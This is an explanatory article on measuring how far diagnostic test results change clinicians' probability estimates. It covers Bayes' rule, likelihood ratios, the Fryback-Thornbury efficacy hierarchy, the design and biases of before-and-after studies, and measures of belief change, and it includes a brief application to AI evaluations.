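# Measuring whether test results change decision-makers' beliefs

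## What it means for a test result to change a clinician's mind

Diagnostic-thinking efficacy is the extent to which a test result changes what a clinician believes about a patient's diagnosis. Medical researchers have studied it since the early 1970s, at first for X-rays and later for laboratory and genetic tests. They usually run a before-and-after study, in which they ask a clinician how probable a diagnosis is (the pre-test estimate), show the clinician the result, and ask again (the post-test estimate). The two estimates can be identical even when the test is very accurate.

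AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a 40-year-old woman with vague chest pain and no cardiac risk factors. She has an abnormal result on an exercise stress test, which records the heart under exertion. She still probably does not have coronary artery disease, because the probability was so low before the test. Suppose her doctor had put it at 2%. The doctor may now raise that estimate to 10%, or may dismiss the result as a false alarm and stay at 2%. The test's published accuracy is the same in either case. It describes how the test performs in groups of patients whose true condition the researchers know, so it can't be used to work out what this doctor believed before the test or how the result changed that belief.

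### The arithmetic of a revised belief

Two figures usually summarise accuracy. Sensitivity is the proportion of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the proportion of people without it who test negative. To measure either, researchers compare the test's results with a reference standard, the best available method for later determining who really has the disease. Researchers have used coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, as the reference standard for the stress test, according to *Rationale for Assessment of Diagnostic Technology*.

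Sensitivity is the probability of a result given the disease. The doctor has the result already and wants the probability of the disease. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

P(disease | result) = P(result | disease) × P(disease) / P(result)

Here P(disease) is the pre-test probability and P(disease | result), read "the probability of disease given the result", is the post-test probability. The same rule holds for the absence of disease. Divide the first version by the second and the awkward term P(result) cancels, which leaves a much simpler rule about odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not occur, so a probability of 30% is odds of 0.30/0.70, or 3 to 7. In this form Bayes' rule is:

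post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the disease is present than if it is absent. A test with only two possible results has two of them, which *Bayes at the Bedside*, an article on a blood marker for multiple sclerosis, writes out as follows:

- positive result: sensitivity / (1 − specificity)
- negative result: (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

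A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds of disease unchanged. A ratio further above 1 is stronger evidence for the disease, and a ratio closer to 0 is stronger evidence against it.

Suppose a doctor puts the probability that a patient has some disease at 30%, and the test for it has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. The pre-test odds are about 0.43. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.10 = 9, so the post-test odds are about 3.86. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability, 3.86/4.86, or about 79%. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.90, or about 0.11, and the same steps give a probability of 4.5%.

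AHRQ recommends teaching this by counting people. Of 1,000 patients like this one, 300 have the disease and 700 do not. The test is positive in 270 of the 300 and in 70 of the 700, so 270 of the 340 patients with positive results (79%) have the disease. Of the 660 with negative results, 30 (4.5%) have it. To avoid the arithmetic, clinicians can lay a ruler across a Fagan nomogram, a chart with one scale each for the pre-test probability, the likelihood ratio and the post-test probability. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* includes an example in which a pre-test probability of 40% and a likelihood ratio of 10 give a post-test probability of 85%. The exact answer is 87%, so the chart is accurate enough for bedside use.

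### How much depends on the starting point

The same test, with the same 90% sensitivity and specificity, does very different things to doctors who start in different places:

| Pre-test probability | After a positive result | After a negative result | Share of patients who test positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% | 11% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% | 14% |
| 30% | 79% | 4.5% | 34% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
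| 90% | 99% | 50% | 82% |

*Advancements in Diagnosis of Neoplastic and Inflammatory Skin Diseases* gives the rule of thumb that testing has little effect when the pre-test probability is below 5% or above 90%. The table supports only a weaker version of that rule. At 5%, about six patients in seven test negative, and the doctor's estimate for them falls to under 1%, a change hardly anyone would notice. For the seventh, who tests positive, the estimate rises from 5% to 32%. At 90%, a negative result lowers the estimate to 50%. Surprising results are therefore rare near the extremes, but they should change the doctor's estimate a lot.

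The bottom row also explains how doctors can come to overrate a test. *The Law of Chance as Applied to Diagnostic Tests* (1914), an unsigned note, considers a test with the same accuracy as the one used here, positive in 90% of cases of a disease and in 10% of other cases. Its writer noticed that the average practitioner, put off by the trouble and expense, used new tests only where the disease was already quite probable, and gradually became firmly convinced of their value. A doctor who tests only patients with a 90% chance of disease will find that positive results are right about 99 times in 100. But calling all of those patients ill without testing them would have been right 90 times in 100, so most of the test's record comes from the judgement the doctor made before ordering it.

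The worked case also assumes that the published likelihood ratio still applies once the doctor has taken a history and examined the patient, which may not be true. In *Redundancy of single diagnostic test evaluation*, Moons, van Es and colleagues (1999) objected that studies commonly evaluate one test alone, whereas doctors always judge a test alongside other information. The correct multiplier is the probability of the result given the disease *and* everything the doctor already knows, divided by its probability given no disease and that same knowledge. For example, a scan might be positive whenever the patient has a swelling that the doctor can feel by hand, and negative otherwise. Evaluated alone, the scan might have 90% sensitivity and specificity. After the examination, its likelihood ratio is exactly 1, because the doctor can already predict the result whether or not the patient is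 ill. She should therefore not change her estimate, although a colleague who has read the request form but not examined the patient should change his a great deal.

Published accuracy figures can also be wrong. Early studies of radionuclide ventriculography, a heart scan that uses a radioactive tracer, put its specificity for coronary artery disease at 93%. *Rationale for Assessment of Diagnostic Technology* cites later work that put it at 49%, and attributes the earlier figure to biased selection of patients. Assuming a sensitivity of 90%, a doctor who trusted the early studies and thought a patient had a 30% chance of disease should have raised her estimate to 85% after a positive scan. With the later figure, she should have raised it only to 43%. She would have calculated correctly from the early studies, but most of her 55-point increase would have been a mistake.

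Few doctors do this calculation while seeing a patient. AHRQ acknowledges that explicit calculation may not be feasible in practice, and reports that clinicians generally overestimate the chance of disease both before and after testing. Someone therefore has to ask a doctor what estimate she reached, because the formula only gives the estimate she should reach from a given starting point.

### Level 3 of six

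*The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (Fryback and Thornbury, 1991) places this question in a hierarchy of six levels. Level 1 is the technical quality of the images. Level 2 is diagnostic accuracy, including sensitivity and specificity. Level 3 is whether the information changes the referring physician's diagnostic thinking, and level 4 is its effect on the plan for managing the patient. Level 5 is the effect on the patient's health, and level 6 is the balance of costs and benefits to society. On their account, success at each lower level is necessary but not sufficient for success at higher levels.

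The scheme builds on the work of Lee B. Lusted, who in the early 1970s chaired an American College of Radiology committee on the efficacy of X-ray examinations. *Proposals for a Phased Evaluation of Medical Tests* (Lijmer, Leeflang and Bossuyt, 2009) recounts that the committee already separated a change in the probability of a diagnosis from a change in planned therapy, and both from whether the patient ended up better off. *Efficacy of diagnostic X-ray examination* (1978), a letter to the medical journal *JAMA*, credits Thornbury, Fryback and their colleague Edwards with developing and piloting a way for the committee to measure the change in diagnostic probability using physicians' own probability assessments.

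Hayeems, Dimmock and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical utility of genomic sequencing*, phrase level 3 as two questions: whether the test helps a clinician come to a diagnosis, and whether it changes the clinician's pre-test estimate of the probability of a specific disease. Both questions concern the test's effect on the clinician rather than its performance in the laboratory. The second also covers results that only strengthen or weaken a suspicion, so a doctor whose estimate rises from 79% to 95% has changed her thinking even though her leading diagnosis is the same.

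Researchers have mostly studied the lower levels. Radiology research rarely goes beyond technical quality and accuracy, according to the review *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology*. *Beyond Accuracy* describes much the same pattern in the trials that manufacturers of laboratory tests run before launch. Those trials often produce substantial data for the US Food and Drug Administration on levels 1 and 2, but this may not be enough for the insurers who decide whether to pay.

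### Why a changed belief may change nothing else

Fryback and Thornbury call a change in thinking a "logical prerequisite" for a change in management, because a physician chooses a plan based on what she believes is wrong with the patient. If she believes the same thing after the result as before, she has no new reason to choose differently. The claim fits best where physicians act on their own judgement. A hospital protocol, for example, may send every patient with a positive result to a specialist, whatever the doctor believes. Hayeems and colleagues keep the first three levels in strict order but let the effects on treatment, patients and society arise independently of one another.

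The converse fails much more often. Doctors treat once the probability of disease passes some treatment threshold, and a belief can move a long way without crossing it. *DECIDE-Lab*, a mathematical framework for choosing laboratory tests, derives the threshold from what is at stake:

threshold = harm / (benefit + harm)

Harm is how much worse off a healthy person is for being treated, and benefit is how much better off a sick person is. If the two are equal, the treatment threshold is 50%. The doctor in the worked case would then treat after a positive result (79%), but not before the test (30%) or after a negative result (4.5%), so her decision depends on the result. If the benefit is instead 24 times the harm, as it might be for a cheap, mild drug against a dangerous infection, the threshold drops to 4%. All three probabilities are above 4%, so she would prescribe the drug without the test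 and after either result, even though a positive result raises her estimate by 49 points and a negative one lowers it by about 25. Within this framework, a test has positive value, before counting its cost, only if at least one possible result would change the action.

*Rationale for Assessment of Diagnostic Technology* cites randomised trials of emergency endoscopy (inspection with a camera on a flexible tube) in patients bleeding from the stomach or nearby. The doctors gained more diagnostic information, but rates of surgery, length of stay and deaths did not change. The chapter's other example is magnetic resonance imaging in multiple sclerosis, at a time when the disease had no effective therapy. The scans showed damage in the brain better than any earlier method, but doctors did not use the extent of the damage to choose a treatment.

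Researchers do not have to study the levels in order. Lijmer and colleagues point out that Fryback and Thornbury never proposed them as successive phases of research, though readers have often taken them that way.

### AI evaluations

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. Some are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Others are trials in which people attempt a task with or without the system's help. Developers may use the results to decide whether to release a system and with what safeguards, and regulators may use them to decide what to require of developers.

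*Artificial intelligence in radiology* adapts Fryback and Thornbury's levels to sort the evidence on commercial AI software for medical imaging. That software is part of the medical test, and the doctor wants to learn about the patient. In an AI evaluation, the AI system takes the place of the patient, and the developer or regulator takes the place of the doctor.

The same arithmetic applies to AI evaluations. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a new system can do some dangerous task, runs an evaluation as accurate as the test in the worked case, and the system passes. The developer should now be 99% sure. If the company's policy was to add safeguards whenever that probability was above 50%, it would have added them anyway. The result changed the developer's belief slightly, but we can tell only because the example gives the initial 90%. The published score of a real evaluation does not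 include that number, so somebody has to ask the developer for it before the result comes in.

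## Collecting estimates before and after a result

Researchers running a before-and-after study need to collect the first estimate before the respondent, the person whose beliefs they are measuring, knows the result. They then have to make sure that only the result explains the difference between the two answers. Guyatt, Tugwell and colleagues (1986) set out what such a study needs in *The role of before-after studies of therapeutic impact*. Their advice is about changes in treatment plans, which is level 4 of Fryback and Thornbury's hierarchy, but most of it works equally well for probabilities. In *A framework for clinical evaluation of diagnostic technologies* (1986), the same five researchers listed a test's impact on the health care provider separately, between its accuracy and its effect on therapy.

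### The procedure

1. Define the event whose probability the respondent will estimate.
2. Choose respondents who will act on the result.
3. Record the pre-test estimate and lock it, so that nobody can alter it later.
4. Disclose the result.
5. Record the post-test estimate.
6. Obtain the reference standard when it becomes available.

Monsalve-Hernando, Crespo and colleagues (2018), in *Phase IV noninferiority controlled randomized trial*, did most of this at six Spanish hospitals. Their patients had bloating, diarrhoea or similar symptoms, and might have had hypolactasia, a shortage of the enzyme that digests the milk sugar lactose. The researchers randomly assigned about half to the usual test, which measures hydrogen in the breath after a dose of lactose. The others took a newer test, which measures how much of a breakdown product reaches the urine after the patient drinks a synthetic sugar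 called gaxilose. The researchers aimed to show that the newer test changed doctors' estimates at least about as much as the old one.

The event has to be something another person could later check. The Spanish doctors estimated the probability of hypolactasia rather than of lactose intolerance. This was sensible because every patient already had symptoms of intolerance, so a doctor could have put the probability of intolerance at 100% without knowing anything about the enzyme. Some events also need a deadline. In *Generating pre-test probabilities*, Attia, Sibbritt and colleagues (2004) posted three written cases to doctors in Australia and north-west England and asked for a probability for each. The stroke question covered the next ten years. For a man with chest pain, they asked for the "risk of true ischaemic heart disease". Two doctors who agreed about the patient could have given different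 numbers, because the phrase could mean either that he had narrowed coronary arteries or that they had caused that day's pain.

Respondents should be the people who will act on the result, because their beliefs are the ones that could affect the patient. The Spanish doctors who gave the estimates also chose what to do next, such as adjusting the patient's diet or ordering another test. If a psychiatrist will decide on treatment after a brain scan, the researchers need the psychiatrist's estimate, even though a radiologist may also learn a great deal from the scan.

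They also need enough respondents, and not only enough patients. Estimates from the same doctor tend to resemble each other, so a hundred estimates from five doctors are worth less than a hundred from a hundred doctors:

effective number of estimates = total estimates / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

In this formula, n is the number of estimates per doctor, and ICC, the intra-class correlation, is the share of variation in answers due to differences between doctors. Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues gave written cases to family doctors in England and used an ICC of 0.05 from earlier work (*Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, 2022). Each doctor had two cases, so the divisor was 1.05, a very small correction. If ten doctors each assessed 20 patients and the ICC were the same, the divisor would be 1.95, and their 200 estimates would be equivalent to about 103 independent ones.

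It is best to collect the doctor's pre-test estimate just before she sees the result, once she has the history, the examination findings and the routine test results. If she gives it earlier, the study may credit the new test with changes in her estimate that came from the ordinary work-up. Software can time-stamp and lock her answer before she sees the result, or she can seal it on a paper form.

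Researchers then disclose the result as the doctor would normally receive it, and hold back anything else they have learned. The patients who drank gaxilose repeated the test some days later to check its consistency, but their doctors knew only the original result when they gave their post-test estimates. If a study involves two tests, the order of disclosure matters. *Diagnostic value of amyloid-PET and tau-PET* compares two brain scans used in suspected Alzheimer's disease. Doctors' confidence rose by 18% or 19% after whichever scan they saw first, and by another 4% or 5% after the second. If every doctor had seen the scans in the same order, the first would have seemed roughly four times as informative as the second.

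The same doctor should give the post-test estimate, answering the same question on the same scale, preferably before discussing the result with anyone. The Spanish doctors gave theirs about a month after the pre-test estimate, at the visit where they told the patient the result. They could not look at their earlier answers.

Researchers can calculate how much an estimate changed without a reference standard, but they can't tell whether it moved towards the truth. The Spanish trial had no reference standard apart from the tests it was comparing. With the five-hour version sold in Spain, six of the 68 patients who completed both gaxilose tests had hypolactasia according to only one of them. Unless these patients' enzyme levels had changed within days, one of each patient's two results was wrong. A doctor who followed the original result could have moved her estimate away from the truth.

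### The form of the answer

Suppose a doctor sees a patient whose memory is failing. Before a scan she puts Alzheimer's disease at 60%, frontotemporal dementia at 25% and everything else at 15%. After the scan she swaps the figures for the two named diseases. What the researchers see depends on what they asked her for:

| What the researchers ask for | Before | After | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
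| Probability of Alzheimer's disease | 60% | 25% | Down 35 points |
| A word for the chance of Alzheimer's disease | "Likely" | "Unlikely" | A different word |
| Confidence in the leading diagnosis | 60% | 60% | None |
| Probabilities over all the diagnoses | 60 / 25 / 15 | 25 / 60 / 15 | 35 points moved from one disease to another |

Confidence in the leading diagnosis is a popular measure, at least in dementia research, but the table shows that it can miss a large change in belief. Kourtidis and colleagues found the same problem with real answers. Their doctors read a short description of a patient, gave a diagnosis, and rated their certainty in it from 0 to 10. They then read more about the patient and answered again. In the cases where they had no other help, average certainty was 5.68 in the initial diagnosis and 5.62 in the final one, even though the doctors had changed their diagnosis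 in 47% of those cases. The researchers could detect the change in belief because they had also asked for a new rating of the *initial* diagnosis, and average certainty in that had fallen to 4.96.

Altomare, Barkhof and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Effect of Early vs Late Amyloid Positron Emission Tomography*, studied amyloid PET, a scan for the protein deposits found in Alzheimer's disease, at eight European memory clinics. They compared doctors' confidence only where the diagnosis had stayed the same. This avoids subtracting confidence in one disease from confidence in another, but it leaves out every patient whose doctor switched diagnosis. It also leaves out the 43% of patients who had no diagnosis at the start. The confidence scale ran from 50% to 100% in steps of 5, so a doctor who puts three diseases at 40%, 35% and 25% can't mark her real confidence in the leading diagnosis.

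A probability from 0 to 100% for one named event is easier to interpret, provided that 0 means impossible and 100% means certain. In the Spanish trial, 0 stood for "very improbable" and 100 for "definitely probable", so a doctor who considered hypolactasia very improbable but possible might have marked 0. Better labels would be "certainly absent" and "certainly present". Even with those labels, some people choose 0 or 100% without being certain. A number of the doctors surveyed by Attia and colleagues gave 100% before any test, perhaps because they assume that patients have the disease until someone proves otherwise. A probability of 100% means infinite odds, and under Bayes' rule no result with a likelihood ratio above zero could lower it. Researchers could ask about such answers immediately, before making them final.

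Verbal categories are attractive because doctors already write them down. Chen, Nagendran and colleagues (2021), in *The diagnostic certainty levels of junior clinicians*, examined how much certainty was expressed in 850 admission records at a London hospital. Of these, 420 gave a single diagnosis, 309 of them without any word about certainty. The researchers could sort the other 111 into four grades, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". They could not grade the 430 records with several diagnoses, because some listed alternatives, some listed coexisting diseases, and some listed a disease along with its complications. For these they recorded only whether any uncertainty appeared. They also point out that different people mean different things by "likely". Each term also covers a range of probabilities, so the doctor in AHRQ's chest-pain example, whose estimate went from 2% to 10%, might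 well write "very unlikely" both times.

Asking for a probability for each of several diagnoses keeps the most information, but it takes longer, and the list itself can affect the answers. Kourtidis and colleagues cite earlier work in which splitting "other" into named diseases lowered the probability that people gave to their leading diagnosis. Researchers therefore have to show the same list before and after the result. If a patient can have both "Alzheimer's disease" and "cerebrovascular disease", the probabilities needn't add up to 100%, and a doctor forced to make them do so will distort at least one. Adding "both" as a separate option solves this.

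If the test is mainly for one disease, a single probability is probably enough. The full list is worth collecting when a negative result for one disease would make the doctor suspect another.

### Real patients and written cases

With a written case, researchers can give hundreds of doctors the same facts. The 819 doctors who answered Attia and colleagues gave estimates from about 5% to 100% on each of the three cases. Researchers could not have learned this from an ordinary clinic, where each patient usually has one doctor and two estimates may differ only because the patients do. Written cases are also quick. Doctors in the study by Kourtidis and colleagues took about ten minutes on average to do two cases and a questionnaire, so they had little chance to learn anything else between answers.

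Whoever writes a case can strongly influence the answers. One of Attia's cases was a woman with a painful, slightly swollen calf three weeks after surgery. A validated decision rule put her chance of a serious clot at 17%, but about 90% of the Australian doctors missed that figure by 30 percentage points or more. Attia and colleagues think a single detail was probably responsible. Her calf was 2 cm bigger than the other one, which sounds alarming, but the rule only counts a difference of 3 cm. In a before-and-after study using this case, most respondents' first estimates would have been far too high, and it would be hard to know whether they make the same mistake with real patients.

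Doctors judging a written case also can't examine the patient or ask about missing details, and no one is harmed if they are wrong. With real patients, they have more reason to think hard, and researchers can compare their answers with what they actually do. Zwan, Bouwman and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic impact of [18F]flutemetamol PET in early-onset dementia*, checked the changes that neurologists reported after an amyloid scan against the hospital's medical records.

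Collecting estimates during real care takes time and many patients. If patients have a 5% chance of disease, only 14% of them will test positive on the test from the earlier worked case, so researchers who want to see how doctors respond to 50 positive results will need about 360 patients. With written cases, they can make half the results positive. This may partly explain why most of the evidence comes from simulated cases or from questionnaires after the event. Chen and colleagues mention a systematic review that looked only for studies recording certainty in clinical decisions in real time and found nine.

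### Other reasons for a different answer

The most obvious rival explanation for a changed estimate is that the doctor learned something else between the two estimates. In the Spanish trial, the estimates were a month apart. In the study by Zwan and colleagues, the scan took place an average of 71 days after the initial evaluation, with a standard deviation of 136 days, so some patients must have waited far longer. During such a gap, a patient may get worse, a relative may describe something new, or another test result may come back. Researchers can ask for a fresh estimate minutes before disclosing the result and use that as the pre-test estimate. Where they can't, they should at least record what else the doctor learned.

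Some researchers reconstruct the pre-test estimate afterwards, from memory or from patients' charts. Memory is unreliable because people who know how something turned out tend to remember having expected it (hindsight bias). A doctor who would have said 30% before a positive result may recall having thought 50%. If her estimate is now 79%, her change will appear to be 29 points instead of 49. Charts avoid this problem but often contain no estimate, so the researcher has to guess one. Staub, Lord and colleagues (2012), in *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes*, ask researchers to report whether clinicians recorded their plans in advance on dedicated forms or someone inferred the plans from charts.

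Even a properly recorded pre-test estimate may differ from what the doctor would say if no test were coming. Meads and Davenport (2009), in *Quality assessment of diagnostic before-after studies*, warn that a clinician may put off a definite diagnosis when she knows that another test is on its way. Staub and colleagues see the main weakness of before-after studies in how clinicians plan treatment: they may be less cautious with a pre-test plan, such as an intention to operate, than they would be in practice, because they know they can revise it. Both habits make the test look more influential than it is. Researchers can ask the doctor to answer as if she had to decide today, though she may find that hard to imagine when the test is already booked.

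If doctors enrol only the patients who puzzle them, the average change in their estimates will be larger than in ordinary use, because the same test moves an estimate of 50% much further than an estimate of 1%. The usual remedy is to enrol consecutive patients, meaning everyone who arrives with the problem in question. Altomare and colleagues instead included only patients whose physician felt that knowing their amyloid status could increase diagnostic confidence and alter the diagnosis or treatment. That is a reasonable way to choose patients for a scan, but it means the results apply to cases where the doctor already expected the scan to help. Patients can also drop out after enrolment. Meads and Davenport cite figures showing that between 4.3% and 10% of people react to MRI so badly that staff have to modify, postpone or cancel the scan, and these patients may differ from those who tolerate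 it.

Anchoring has the opposite effect, holding the post-test estimate too close to the pre-test one. Kourtidis and colleagues found that each extra point of initial certainty, on their 10-point scale, multiplied the odds of a changed diagnosis by about 0.8. They interpret this as resistance to new information. The figure alone doesn't prove resistance, because a doctor who starts at 90% should need stronger evidence to switch than one who starts at 60%. It would be better evidence if doctors changed their estimates less than their starting points justified.

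A before-and-after study may also strengthen anchoring by making respondents commit to a number. Monsalve-Hernando's team hid the earlier answers partly for this reason, and the month's delay presumably helped doctors forget them. But new information can also arrive during a delay long enough for people to forget their answers. If researchers have to choose, a short interval is probably better, since they can measure the effect of anchoring with a comparison group.

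Respondents may also want to look responsive. A doctor who has ordered an expensive scan, and knows that a researcher is watching to see whether it affects her, may feel she ought to report some effect. Meads and Davenport mention a possible subconscious bias about the benefits of new technology. As a safeguard, an independent clinician could review the same case with and without the result and judge how much it contributed. In a written case, researchers could give some respondents a result that carries no information about the disease, with a likelihood ratio of 1. Any consistent change in their estimates would then have to come from something other than the evidence.

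Being asked for an estimate may itself change how a doctor thinks. Chen and colleagues suggest that rating certainty might act as a "cognitive brake" on over- or underconfident doctors. They would welcome this effect in a hospital, but it complicates a study, because a doctor who has stopped to choose a number may interpret the result more carefully than colleagues who were never asked for one. Practice with one case can also affect the next. Kourtidis and colleagues showed their doctors a list of possible diagnoses with one of two cases. Certainty fell by an average of 1.09 points over both cases when the list came with the first case, compared with 0.63 when it came with the second. The researchers suspect that doctors who saw the list first applied what they had learned from it to the case without one.

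### Asking twice without a result

Researchers can measure several of these effects together by asking a comparison group the same question twice and showing them nothing in between. Any change in that group's answers comes from time, other information, second thoughts or carelessness with the scale.

Altomare and colleagues assigned one group of patients to an amyloid scan within a month and another to a scan after about eight months. (In a third group, the doctor chose when to scan.) They asked the doctors for a diagnosis at the start and again after three months. By then, the diagnosis had changed for 44% of the early-scan patients and 11% of those still waiting for a scan. Without the waiting group, readers would have credited the scan with all 44 points, although about a quarter of those changes would have happened anyway. The larger American study IDEAS, with 11,409 patients, had no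 control group, so it can't show how many of the changes it recorded would have happened without a scan.

Among patients who kept a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, average confidence rose by 14 points with an early scan and by 1 point without. But individual ratings can change a lot even when the average change is close to zero, because rises and falls cancel. They don't cancel when researchers ignore the direction of each change and average the sizes, so random error alone can look like a change in belief. Suppose a doctor's real opinion stays the same, but each of her answers differs from it by a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Her two answers will differ by an average of 2 × 10/√π, or about 11 points, without any new evidence.

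Monsalve-Hernando and colleagues averaged the sizes of the changes in this way and got 32 points for the gaxilose test and 24 for the breath test. These figures support the claim that the newer test changed doctors' estimates at least as much as the older one did. They can't establish how much either test changed the estimates, because every patient took one of the two tests. Without a group that took neither, we don't know how much of each average came from random variation in the doctors' estimates or from other information they received during the month.

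A comparison group that has given a pre-test estimate can't reveal what giving one does, since both groups have done it. For that, researchers need some respondents whom they question only afterwards. Psychologists call the full arrangement a Solomon four-group design:

| Group | Gives a pre-test estimate | Sees the result | Gives a final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | Yes |
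| C | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | No | No | Yes |

The difference between groups A and B is the effect of the result on people who have already committed to an estimate. If C's final estimates respond more strongly to the result than A's, the early question has probably anchored people in A to their first estimates. If B and D differ, the early question affects people even without a result. Few hospitals could find enough patients for four groups, but with written cases, four groups take little extra work.

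An easier compromise for studies of real patients is to ask each doctor for her estimate twice before she sees the result and once after. The difference between her first two estimates shows how much her answers vary without the result, and this can be compared with the change after she sees it. However, the extra question may make her more committed to her early estimate.

### Randomising who sees the result

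A comparison group is only useful if it resembles the group that sees the result. If doctors choose which patients to scan, they will scan the puzzling ones, and the unscanned patients' diagnoses will be steadier even if the scan has no effect. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups, so other information should also arrive at about the same rate in both. Altomare and colleagues found that patients in their different groups had undergone additional diagnostic examinations about equally often.

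Researchers still have to include everyone in each group in the analysis. The figures of 44% and 11% exclude patients who did not follow the protocol, 19 in the early-scan group but only one in the waiting group. If the diagnosis had stayed the same for all 19, the early-scan figure would fall to 41%, so the omission hardly affects the conclusion here.

A harder problem is that doctors in the waiting group knew a scan was coming. Some may have held back a firm diagnosis for that reason, a habit that Meads and Davenport warn about. This would exaggerate the benefit of scanning early. After three months, doctors were at least 90% confident in their diagnosis for only 11% of the waiting patients, compared with 40% of those scanned early. The trial cannot show how many of the waiting patients' doctors would have made a firm diagnosis if they had expected no scan.

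Randomising when doctors see the result, rather than which patients are tested, would help with this. Every patient has the scan, and every doctor gives a pre-test estimate without knowing which group the patient is in. A computer then decides whether the doctor sees the result immediately or only after giving a second estimate. Doctors in both groups therefore have the same reason to be careful with the first estimate. The delay need last only a few minutes, so it hardly affects the patient's care, though doctors treating an emergency might reasonably refuse even that.

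Randomisation does not remove the wish to look responsive, because only the doctors who see a result have anything to respond to. A trial that compares two tests, as the Spanish one did, handles this better because doctors in both groups see a result and presumably feel similar pressure to react to it, unless they favour the newer test.

It is also possible to randomise correctly and then compare the wrong numbers. The doctor in that worked case, who started at 30%, ends at 79% for the 34% of her patients who test positive and at 4.5% for the other 66%. Her average post-test estimate is

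0.34 × 79% + 0.66 × 4.5% ≈ 30%

which is where she started. This is true of any test if the respondent applies Bayes' rule correctly and her starting probability is right. So if researchers compared average final estimates between doctors who saw the result and doctors who didn't, they would find no difference even for an excellent test. They have to look at the size of each change, or separate the positive results from the negative ones. Staub and colleagues insist on the second of these for treatment plans, since otherwise nobody can tell how far a change in plan depended on what the test found.

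### Checking published studies

In the late 2000s, Meads and Davenport reviewed the use of brain scans in people with psychosis for NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service in England on treatments and tests. CT or MRI scans might reveal a tumour or another physical cause that the psychiatrist hadn't suspected. The reviewers had to decide how far to trust 24 before-and-after studies. They couldn't find a checklist for studies of this kind, so they adapted QUADAS, a set of 14 questions about studies of test accuracy.

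They dropped two of the questions. One was whether the reference standard was likely to be right, since they presumed that the scans were. The other was whether the reference standard was independent of the test under study, which makes little sense when the "after" assessment always includes everything from the "before" assessment. They then added four questions of their own:

- Did the researchers recruit patients consecutively?
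- Why did some patients not receive a scan?
- Did the researchers collect the clinical information prospectively?
- Who examined the patients, and who read the scans?

Meads and Davenport also compared Guyatt's criteria with QUADAS and found that neither covered everything. The table below lists the main criteria and what the two reviewers could establish about each.

| What Guyatt and colleagues asked for | What Meads and Davenport did or found |
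|---|---|
| A clear clinical reason for the test | Patients could enter a study for clinical reasons, through routine scanning on admission, or for research; the checklist did not capture this well |
| Consecutive patients with a specific clinical problem | Added as a new question |
| Pre-test plans recorded before anyone knows the new result | Partly covered by the new question about prospective collection |
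| A complete work-up before the new test | Studies often left unclear which other assessments the patients had undergone |
| Post-test plans made without sight of the pre-test plans, and ideally an independent review of what the test contributed | The checklist did not ask about independent review |
| A reference standard for every patient, if the new test is not one itself | Presumed unnecessary, although CT is known to make errors |
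| Criteria for what counts as an impact, fixed in advance | Not on the checklist |

Most of the studies were poorly reported. The reviewers usually could not tell whether the person reading the scan already knew the results of other assessments or had the same clinical information as in normal practice. Most studies also left it unclear how the scan had changed the diagnosis, which a before-and-after study should show. Meads and Davenport concede that their checklist gave them little more insight into how a study's flaws had affected the direction of its results. They had two experienced reviewers and no objective test of whether the questions worked, and they describe their paper as the start of a process. Three years later, Staub and colleagues reported that studies of changes in patient management still had no accepted guidelines for design, reporting or appraisal.

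The scans showed little that would affect treatment and that doctors had not already suspected from the history or examination. NICE recommended against scanning everyone with a first episode of psychosis. The weakness of the method may matter less when the finding is of little benefit, as here. Meads and Davenport cite Guyatt's view that before-and-after studies tend to favour the new test, so if one finds no benefit, a stronger study is unlikely to find any. This argument holds when doctors have withheld their early diagnoses or put forward only their puzzling patients, because both inflate the apparent effect. It is less reliable when researchers reconstructed the pre-test view from old charts or respondents stuck to their first answer, because a useful test could then appear to have changed nothing.

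## Turning two estimates into a measure of change

Researchers can compare a doctor's pre-test and post-test estimates in several ways, and the choice of measure affects which changes look large. Let p be the pre-test estimate and q the post-test estimate, both as fractions between 0 and 1. The table applies five measures to four changes in estimate. The first two changes are from the worked case, in which the doctor starts at 30% and uses a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity.

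| Measure | Formula | 30% to 79% | 30% to 4.5% | 50% to 60% | 0.3% to 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed difference | q − p | +49 points | −25 points | +10 points | +1.2 points |
| Absolute difference | q − p without its sign | 49 points | 25 points | 10 points | 1.2 points |
| Implied likelihood ratio | [q/(1 − q)] / [p/(1 − p)] | 9 | 0.11 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| Logarithm of that ratio | log₂ of the line above | +3.2 | −3.2 | +0.6 | +2.3 |
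| Reduction in entropy | H(p) − H(q), defined below | 0.15 bits | 0.61 bits | 0.03 bits | −0.08 bits |

### Points or odds

A change from 50% to 60% is about eight times as big as a change from 0.3% to 1.5% in percentage points, but it is much smaller when measured by the ratio of the odds. The first change multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the second multiplies them by about 5.

Dividing the doctor's post-test odds by her pre-test odds gives the implied likelihood ratio, which shows how strong she took the result to be. This calculation rearranges Bayes' rule to find the ratio she implicitly used, whether or not she knows the rule.

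Which measure is better depends on what the researchers want to know. Points are better for planning how many people will need treatment. Among 1,000 similar patients, a doctor who goes from 50% to 60% expects 100 more cases of disease, and one who goes from 0.3% to 1.5% expects 12 more. Odds are better for learning how much weight doctors put on a result, because equally strong evidence changes an estimate by a different number of points depending on where the doctor starts. A positive result in the worked case has a likelihood ratio of 9, so it should add 7 points for a doctor who starts at 1%, 49 for one who starts at 30%, and 9 for one who starts at 90%.

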